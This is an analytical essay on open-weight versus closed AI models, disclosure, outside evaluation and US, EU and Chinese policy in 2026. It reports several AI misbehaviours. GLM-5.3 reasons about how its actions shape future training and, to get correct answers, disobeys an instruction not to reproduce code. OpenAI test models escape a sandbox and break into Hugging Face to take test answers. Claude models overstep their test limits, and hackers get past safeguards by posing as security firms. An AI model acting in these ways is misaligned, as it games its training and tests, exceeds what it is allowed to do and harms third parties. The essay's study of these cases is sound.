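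Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. Private disclosure can help a regulator act, but independent researchers cannot check what is disclosed. The report covers 13 developers and draws on more than 150 papers, articles and other documents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

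Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is one exception to this trend. It argues claim by claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models is low, and lists ways in which the argument might be wrong. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first sceptical of such reports but came to value them for alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose, provided the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

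The public version left out some important doubts. It said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although the company thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both descriptions fit the same number, but the public one sounds more reassuring.

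### Testing a model that anyone can download

Researchers can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and the developer can't edit their findings. Several groups examined GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in late summer 2026.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports an observation from a review of standard behavioural tests for the safety organisation Apollo Research. In its written reasoning, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might affect its later training, although nothing in the task mentioned training. In some cases, it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the behaviour and make it more likely in future.

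A model with goals its developer didn't intend could use such reasoning to hide them, behaving well during training so that its goals stayed unchanged, then pursuing them after release. In Apollo's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, so the finding is evidence of a worrying ability but not of a plan to deceive anyone.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on 13 simulated attacks that the security company Irregular set up. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In separate tests, Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer.

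Even a competitor could look for flaws in GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the model for Anthropic and got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic benefits commercially from this comparison, but anyone who doubts the figures for GLM-5.3 can download the model and test it. Government evaluators can also work quickly, as CAISI (2026) did when it finished assessing the previous version, GLM-5.2, 22 days after release.

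But outsiders can learn only part of what they need to know from a finished model. Højmark and Newman guess that GLM-5.3's reasoning about training grew out of attempts to work out what would earn it rewards. Checking this would require training records, which don't come with the weights. Tests of published weights also come too late to stop a release. Højmark and Newman urge developers who see a model reasoning this way during training to disclose it, and want outside evaluators to study models while training is under way.

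### Examining a company from the inside

METR could study material at Anthropic that downloading a model would not reveal, but only with the company's permission. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's argument using only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

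METR had much more access for its November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and say whether the conclusions depended on it. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some deletions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

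Anthropic removed most of the best evidence because it could speed up rivals, a reason that is hard to dismiss. To judge whether AI research is getting out of control, outsiders need to know which tasks AI has taken over and which advances have followed. A rival could use the same details to copy those advances. Anthropic had faced this problem before, in its account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, Anthropic said that its most direct evidence on whether AI was accelerating its research was also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details were "research-sensitive".

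Bostrom favoured openness about safety as long as it didn't reveal too much else. For AI that does AI research, evidence about danger can also show others how to make faster progress. A trusted group could see everything and publish only its conclusions, which would avoid giving rivals the methods. But the public would have to trust that group, and the company could claim to be protecting its methods when it removed evidence that was merely embarrassing.

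Some people don't think METR deserves that trust. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) replies that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, some of whom have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR has also received access to, and free use of, models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

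METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of the model's usefulness. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. These criticisms are evidence against the charge that METR merely protects the company from criticism, but weaker evidence about what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that threatened Anthropic's business.

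### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of its machines. The agent then collected login credentials and spread through several groups of computers over a weekend. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. It did not know which model the agent ran on.

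Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype it never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied it with program packages. They used the flaw to reach the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and took them from its database. OpenAI also found that the models had used four accounts on other services. Fortune (2026) reported that another technology company, Modal Labs, said the agent had accessed its systems too.

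Keeping the model's weights private could not have prevented this harm, because nobody had to steal or download anything. OpenAI later concluded in a technical report that its customer safeguards, which it had deliberately switched off for the test, would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. A closed developer's most dangerous use of a model may therefore take place before release, when outsiders often don't know the model exists.

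An open-weight model helped Hugging Face respond to the attack. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. This took hours instead of the usual days and kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company.

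Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on commercial models, but its chief executive, Clem Delangue, used the incident to argue that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". His company's business depends on open models, but its account of the blocked requests is specific and gives other defenders a practical reason to prepare a model of their own. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders more access to its models' hacking skills. This could solve the refusal problem for organisations approved before an attack, though they would still have to send their data to OpenAI.

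### Misuse and accidents on record

The best-documented misuse of a closed model involves Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used it against dozens of targets around the world. Futurism's *Myth or Legend?* recounts that the hackers got around its safeguards by pretending to work for legitimate security organisations. Anthropic noticed only after the hackers had started using the model.

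Claude has also entered outside systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that occurred during hacking tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to real networks. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only in August, while staff were gathering transcripts for METR, so outside scrutiny helped before METR had read anything. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

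In a different set of tests, the UK government's AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its own report, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic's account.

The record is much thinner for open-weight models. The clearest cases are the fake sexual images of real people that Kapoor and colleagues discussed. Victims and journalists can find such images once people share them. But someone who uses a downloaded model to write a fraudulent email or look for a flaw in a company's website may leave nothing that identifies the model.

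### Why the counts mislead

*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) says that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. The information they have is uneven because closed developers can keep logs and search them for misuse, but nobody can do the same for open models running on millions of private computers.

Suppose people misuse closed and open models 1,000 times each. If closed developers detect half the cases on their services and publish a tenth of those, the public learns of 50. If investigators trace 1% of the cases involving open models, the public learns of 10. Closed models would appear five times as dangerous, although people misused both equally often. Closed models could also appear safer than open ones, since a closed developer can decide not to publish what it finds.

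Hugging Face had a detailed log of the breach but still could not tell whether the attacking agent ran on a closed or an open model. OpenAI could supply the answer because it had records of its own tests. If a criminal had run the same attack with downloaded weights, Hugging Face might never have learned which model the agent used.

The small number of recorded attacks with open weights is weak evidence that open weights are safe. A long list of incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI is also poor evidence that closed models are less safe, partly because these companies test some of the most capable models with safeguards off and look for problems. The individual cases are more useful than the totals because they show how particular safeguards failed.

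### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a middle course between open release and keeping the model to itself. The aim was for these organisations to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. By September they had found more than 10,000, according to Fasano and colleagues.

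Some critics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them. On a combination of about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The dispute arose partly because some early comparisons used a weaker version of the model.

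Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the rise might reflect how much people spent looking for flaws. In the heavily checked program curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its main practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves scarce human time.

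By late June, Anthropic had lost its lead, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber ahead of the newer Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* had warned that such abilities would spread, and cited an estimate that Chinese models were seven months behind. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Glasswing's members received Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. The 129-day gap fits the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI had measured for GLM-5.2.

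Z.ai tried a shorter version of the same approach. KrASIA reported that it held back the weights for about two weeks for more security checks and at first limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users. Those limits no longer applied once the weights were public, leaving only the safeguards that Anthropic's researchers found easy to get around.

Defenders therefore had a head start of about five months over people who could only use open weights. Whether that was enough depends on how many flaws they repaired, not how many they found. If software makers fixed 90% of 10,000 flaws by September, and every user installed the repairs, attackers with GLM-5.3 could still look for the remaining 1,000. Defenders outside the programme benefited only if somebody inside it repaired software they used. Anthropic chose who took part, which gave it considerable power over whose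 systems became safer first. Nobody can count the attacks the programme prevented.

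## What companies, governments and experts propose

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models at a much lower price, and promised to let anyone download it. Some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese models in response. Companies that use such models, compete with them or sell chips to run them then had to say publicly what governments should do about open weights.

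### The dispute over Kimi K3

In 2025 the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, which would have cut off their access to American technology without a licence, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). An interagency committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off because it was wary of raising tensions with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

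Kimi K3 revived these efforts. *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly distilled American models to build Kimi K3. The same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning companies that did this. China denied that its developers had used distillation unfairly and threatened to retaliate against any penalties.

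On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and groups published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government not to restrict open weights. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these three leading sellers of closed models would gain most from restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). By August the letter had more than 250 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX.

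The signatories argued that open weights let businesses use cheap models for everyday tasks, keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They conceded that nobody can recall released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers', and warned that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They asked the government to help researchers and start-ups get computing power, and to keep "the frontier plural" by avoiding premature restrictions. They also wanted the government to distinguish ordinary distillation from unlawful copying.

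The letter's comparison with open-source software supports its economic claims better than its safety claims, because flaws in a downloaded model are much harder to fix for every user than flaws in software.

### Testing instead of a ban

In an Anthropic post of 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called those without dangerous abilities "a public good" and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about the two dangers that worried him most.

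His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services, so whether Chinese companies also release open weights does not affect this risk. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models may be misaligned. He thinks open weights may increase these risks, but that legitimate American businesses, which would obey a ban, are not the most likely to misuse a model.

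Amodei instead proposed that the United States stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. He also proposed requiring all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release.

He declined to sign the letter partly because he doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to reach everyone. He wanted tests to settle such questions, but it is easier to measure what a model helps an attacker do than how quickly hospitals and vaccine makers would respond.

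Compulsory testing has the same weakness Amodei found in a ban. If only the United States required it, a Chinese company could publish untested weights at home and criminals anywhere could download them. He accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it would be in China's interest too.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring any model, including a Chinese open-weight one, to pass tests for cyber risks, biological weapons and loss of human control before it can enter the American market. This requirement might persuade a foreign developer like Moonshot to test its models earlier, if it cared enough about American customers. It would have less influence on a developer that released weights mainly for prestige or to win customers elsewhere.

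The letter and Amodei's post also differ over which poles a multipolar world should have. The signatories want many developers to compete, while Amodei's chip and distillation measures would keep China as a country from catching up. Neither side proposed concentrating AI development in a single Western project. A world with several American companies near the frontier and China well behind would give both sides much of what they want, though it would have only one pole if the poles are countries.

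### Which models the White House exempted

In early June President Trump ordered a framework for testing frontier models, and officials showed it to AI companies on 4 August. Companies can choose to submit a model for a 30-day government review before release. During the review they must limit their employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

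The US framework for reviewing frontier models exempts open-weight models from any country. It defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, according to Axios, which cited people briefed on the White House meetings. Two other reports each correctly described part of the exemption. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, wrote that it applied to models made by US companies. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, which relied on Bloomberg, reported that Chinese models would not face testing.

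Chinese companies would probably not have taken part in the US framework anyway. It depends on developers who want to stay on good terms with the US government, one person familiar with the talks said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). As worded, the framework also cannot be read as restricting open models after their release.

These details come from unnamed people because the White House has kept the text private. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The exemption may be temporary, since Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework.

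The framework currently excludes open-weight models, even though developers can't withdraw them after release as they can closed ones. The exclusion makes more sense if officials mainly want to examine the most capable American models, which are closed, without slowing American companies that compete with China on open weights. It would make little sense if the aim were to catch dangers before it is too late. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a few closed AI companies dominating the market more than it feared Chinese competition.

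The administration has continued to look for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. In November it was considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they used, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service, though it says it runs its few Chinese models only through American providers. Customers would learn more about the products they use, but disclosure would not affect anyone who downloaded a model to commit a crime. By mid-November the government had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models.

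### What each side stands to gain

Many of the participants had money at stake.

| Participant | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | No restrictions on open weights | Wider use of AI increases demand for its chips |
| Start-ups and companies such as DoorDash | No restrictions on open weights | They can build on cheaper models |
| OpenAI and Google | Signed the letter after first staying out | They release some open weights but depend on closed models for their business |
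| Anthropic | No ban, but testing, chip controls and action on distillation | All three measures could hold back competitors |

A company can profit from a policy that also benefits the public, so its commercial interest is mainly a reason to check its claims. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, suspects that the closed developers want regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect large companies from competition in the name of safety. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) sets out this charge. Testing can favour large companies. If a set of tests cost $5 million, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run but only 0.5% to a $1 billion one. Amodei's proposal reduces this problem by exempting less capable models, and it would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

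The start-ups argue that restrictions would raise prices. In a letter quoted in TechCentral.ie's *US v China*, 179 of them told the administration that denying them foreign models would "function as a tax on intelligence". Higher prices would be a real cost of restrictions, but they have no bearing on how dangerous the models are.

Krywko reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote on X that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". In the same post, Ball acknowledged that Kimi K3 seemed to be a very good model.

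One argument for this view is that private investors might stop paying for training if anyone could copy the best models as soon as they appeared, because hosting companies could then sell access without covering the cost of developing them. Governments might end up funding the frontier and deciding what to build. Frontier companies' revenue has grown fast, which suggests that free models have not yet had this effect. But the best models were closed during that growth, so it is weak evidence about the world Ball was describing.

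OpenAI, Ball's employer, signed the letter within days of his post. Signing did not require the company to change its business. The two positions are compatible, because a company can defend the right to release open weights without wanting them to dominate.

### China's two aims

President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues against reading this as a permanent commitment to open weights. Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended the speech by calling for better measures against loss of control. Chinese law emphasizes development and security equally. The phrase "open source and openness" also appeared in a government plan in 2017, before today's language models existed.

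Webster thinks the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. It evidently considered the risks of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases win Chinese companies attention, investment and talent, put Chinese technology into products around the world, and undercut expensive American models. They also help companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves.

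Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this policy. China already monitors its internet closely, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could be a more likely reason for a crackdown. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently weighing export restrictions on AI technology, including open weights.

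A Chinese ban on releasing weights would affect users abroad more than it would affect the number of frontier developers, because Moonshot and its Chinese rivals could still build closed models. People without access to closed models would probably have to rely on American open-weight models, which in early December were further behind the frontier than China's.

### Europe's rules for open models

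The European Union already has binding rules for open models. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers that release weights and basic information about a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the technical documents, but they still have the other two duties.

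This exemption ends if a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model does so if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As a rough rule, training takes six operations for each active weight and each token of text. A model that uses 100 billion weights at a time and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need

6 × (100 billion) × (20 trillion) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

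which is just over the limit. Its developer would have to test it for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents, even if it published the weights.

The EU applies its strictest rules to very capable open models, which the White House scheme left out. It identifies these models partly by whether their training exceeded a threshold of computing power. But computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, since Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's scores with far less of it. Developers that are behind the leaders could learn to train more efficiently and build increasingly capable models while staying below the threshold. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, but only if it knows about the model.

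Developers of open models can't comply in quite the same way as others because they can't easily monitor misuse after release. The EU's voluntary code of practice recognises this, as Özcan and colleagues explain, and encourages these developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on their models. Such warnings may help a careful hospital or bank, but they don't protect against someone who wants the model's dangerous abilities.

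### Earning each step towards open weights

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release as a compromise. Developers would make a model more open only as evidence accumulated that they could manage its risks. They could share more capable models under suitable conditions, and restrict or withhold a model if misuse was a credible threat. Independent evaluators would help set the safety standards, and governments would enforce rules and prepare society for misuse.

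Suppose tests show that a new model gives beginners little help with biology but can break into small companies' networks. The developer might first let selected security researchers use it, then offer it to paying customers with monitoring and account checks. It would publish the weights only if it had good evidence that potential targets were adequately protected.

Tiered release is a stricter standard than a test of marginal risk, because a developer can't justify a release just by pointing to a similar model that is already public. The developer also bears the burden of proof, which is heavy for open weights because the evidence has to cover every version of the model that other people might make. Developers also can't learn from the earlier stages what people will do when nobody can monitor them.

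Competition is another difficulty. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. If a rival's open model is four months behind, a developer that keeps its own weights closed delays public access to its model's abilities by only about four months. The delay is still useful if software makers use it to fix their products, but a lasting restriction would need common standards.

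### The Concordia AI and Z.ai proposal

In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and the developer Z.ai published detailed guidance on when to release model weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies only to models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models, so that it doesn't burden smaller open projects.

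They ask developers to consider together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. Releasing the weights makes it harder to control where the model is used and who misuses it, so an ability that is acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open one. They also ask developers to judge a model by what a skilled and wealthy attacker could make it do with further training. Misuse by beginners matters too, because an expert team could remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for everyone else.

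Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others modify the model | Release the weights with documentation and watch for problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with protective measures | Release in stages, or limit access to selected users |
| Red | Crosses a limit such as serious help with biological weapons | Suspend the release and reassess |

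The yellow zone is the hardest to apply because its protective measures mostly depend on controlling who can use the model, and they stop working once anyone can download it. A developer that releases a yellow-zone model in stages should therefore show that the model has become safe enough for the green zone before publishing the weights.

Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. But Z.ai held back the weights for only about two weeks, and outside testers found the safeguards easy to get around. A developer can therefore follow these steps and still release a model that readily helps with attacks. Z.ai also has a commercial interest in presenting its release as responsible.

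The advice on how much to test has a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues recommend the strictest checks for open models that surpass the closed frontier, standard checks for those level with it and lighter checks for those well below it. As closed models improve, an open model could qualify for the lighter checks and still be more dangerous than anything now available. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by setting absolute limits and advising developers to review the accumulated risk of successive releases.

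They also recognise that a society with better defences can accept more capable open models. But published weights reach every country at once, and a developer might reasonably judge that large banks in Shanghai are ready for a model while small hospitals elsewhere are not.

Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as saying that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights. They omit the report's condition that the models not be capable enough to be dangerous. The new guidance is for models near the frontier, so the citation gives little support to releasing them.

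### Whether open weights make loss of control more likely

Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control among the risks that open weights increase. They say there is "no substantial evidence" that releasing weights raises this risk more than selling access to a closed model does, and promise to add it if such evidence appears.

This is a defensible description of the evidence. The best-documented cases of AI agents entering outside systems during tests involved closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The most capable AIs are closed, so they may be the first that could escape human control. Open weights also help people look for warning signs. For example, Apollo Research could examine how GLM-5.3 reasoned about its own training without working inside Z.ai.

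But few people have looked for the effect. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their review of open models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking before testing it in those areas, but tested only the ordinary version for self-improvement. The lack of evidence would be more reassuring if researchers had run good tests and found nothing.

Open weights could also make loss of control worse. If a closed model starts to pursue dangerous goals, its developer can shut it down everywhere it runs, unless it has already copied itself elsewhere. Nobody can do that for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Some of them may remove its safety training, give it access to money and computers, and let it run unsupervised. Even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by training it on harmless data, as Tse and colleagues themselves warn. Products built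 on an open model can also inherit its flaws.

Openness can also contribute to accidents indirectly, by making the race between developers closer. A developer that fears losing customers to a free model may spend less time checking its own closed one. If an accident resulted, it would involve a closed system, so a comparison of incidents involving open and closed models would miss openness's role.

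This suggests that developers should test for loss of control before releasing weights, since they can't fix the problem afterwards, though it doesn't prove that open weights have increased the danger so far. Tse and colleagues already take this cautious approach to misuse, and they adopt limits from an earlier framework that include loss-of-control risks. Their guidance would be more consistent if it applied the same caution to loss of control.

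### What letters and surveys can show

Many experts supported safety testing well before the dispute over Kimi K3. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of these, 98% agreed that AGI developers should assess risks before deployment and let outsiders audit their models. On average, the specialists agreed with each of the 50 practices listed, including one against open-sourcing powerful models unless the developer could show that doing so was safe enough.

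The result fits both Amodei's call for testing and the proposal for tiered release. But the survey is old, and the researchers chose whom to invite. People who agree on a general principle can also disagree about what counts as safe enough. For example, two people could both support the practice on open-sourcing but disagree about releasing Kimi K3, because one compares it with existing models and the other wants proof that nobody can misuse it.

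Most developers in Mozilla's survey used open models, so restrictions would affect many people's work, but the survey does not measure the risks of open release. Developers who benefit from cheap models are not necessarily well placed to judge the chance of an engineered pandemic, and people who would suffer from one may never use the models.

Surveys and letters can show which policies would have support and which groups would resist them. They are weaker evidence about how dangerous open weights are, especially when the questions concern technology that doesn't exist yet. A company's sacrifices can reveal more about its views than the letters it signs. Moonshot accepted a lower hacking score when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, whereas the letter for open weights did not require signatories to release a model.
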